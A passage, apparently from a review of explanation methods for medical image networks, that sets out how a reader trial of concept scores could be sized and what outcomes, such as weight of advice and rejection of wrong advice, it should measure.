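Decisions by the same reader are not independent, since some people defer to machines more than others. If each reader sees ten cases with wrong advice and the correlation between one reader's decisions is 0.1, the number of decisions per group must be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. That makes 323 decisions, which requires 33 readers per group and 99 in total. The trial would need somewhat more than this, because some photographs are harder than others and it makes more than one comparison. The final tests in the three studies that the review counts as TCAV had 18 participants in total.

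If only a tenth of the advice were wrong, each reader would have to assess 100 photographs to see ten errors. Raising the share of errors to a third would cut that number to 30, but readers might notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. Afterwards, the researchers can compute overall accuracy for a realistic share of errors, as in the table, but they cannot correct for the added suspicion.

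The same trial could measure the other outcomes. To test understanding, the researchers could ask readers how the network's answer would change without the ink, then erase the ink and check. To measure trust, they could record each reader's judgement before and after the advice. For numerical estimates, Nicolson used a measure called weight of advice, which is commonly defined as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

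Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. A sonographer who first estimates 24 weeks, is advised 28 and settles on 27 has moved three of the four weeks, so the weight is 3/4. A useful explanation should raise this weight when the advice is better than the participant's own estimate and lower it when the advice is worse; a general increase in trust would not be enough. Asking for a first estimate may itself make participants rely less on the advice, so all three groups should give one. Questions about whether participants like the explanations should come last.

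Concept scores should count as helping doctors only if readers with real scores reject more wrong advice than both other groups, without rejecting more correct advice. If readers with borrowed scores do equally well, the content of the scores adds nothing. Readers might improve only on the errors of the network with the planted shortcut. Concept scores would then be more useful to people who check a network before a hospital buys it than to doctors treating patients.
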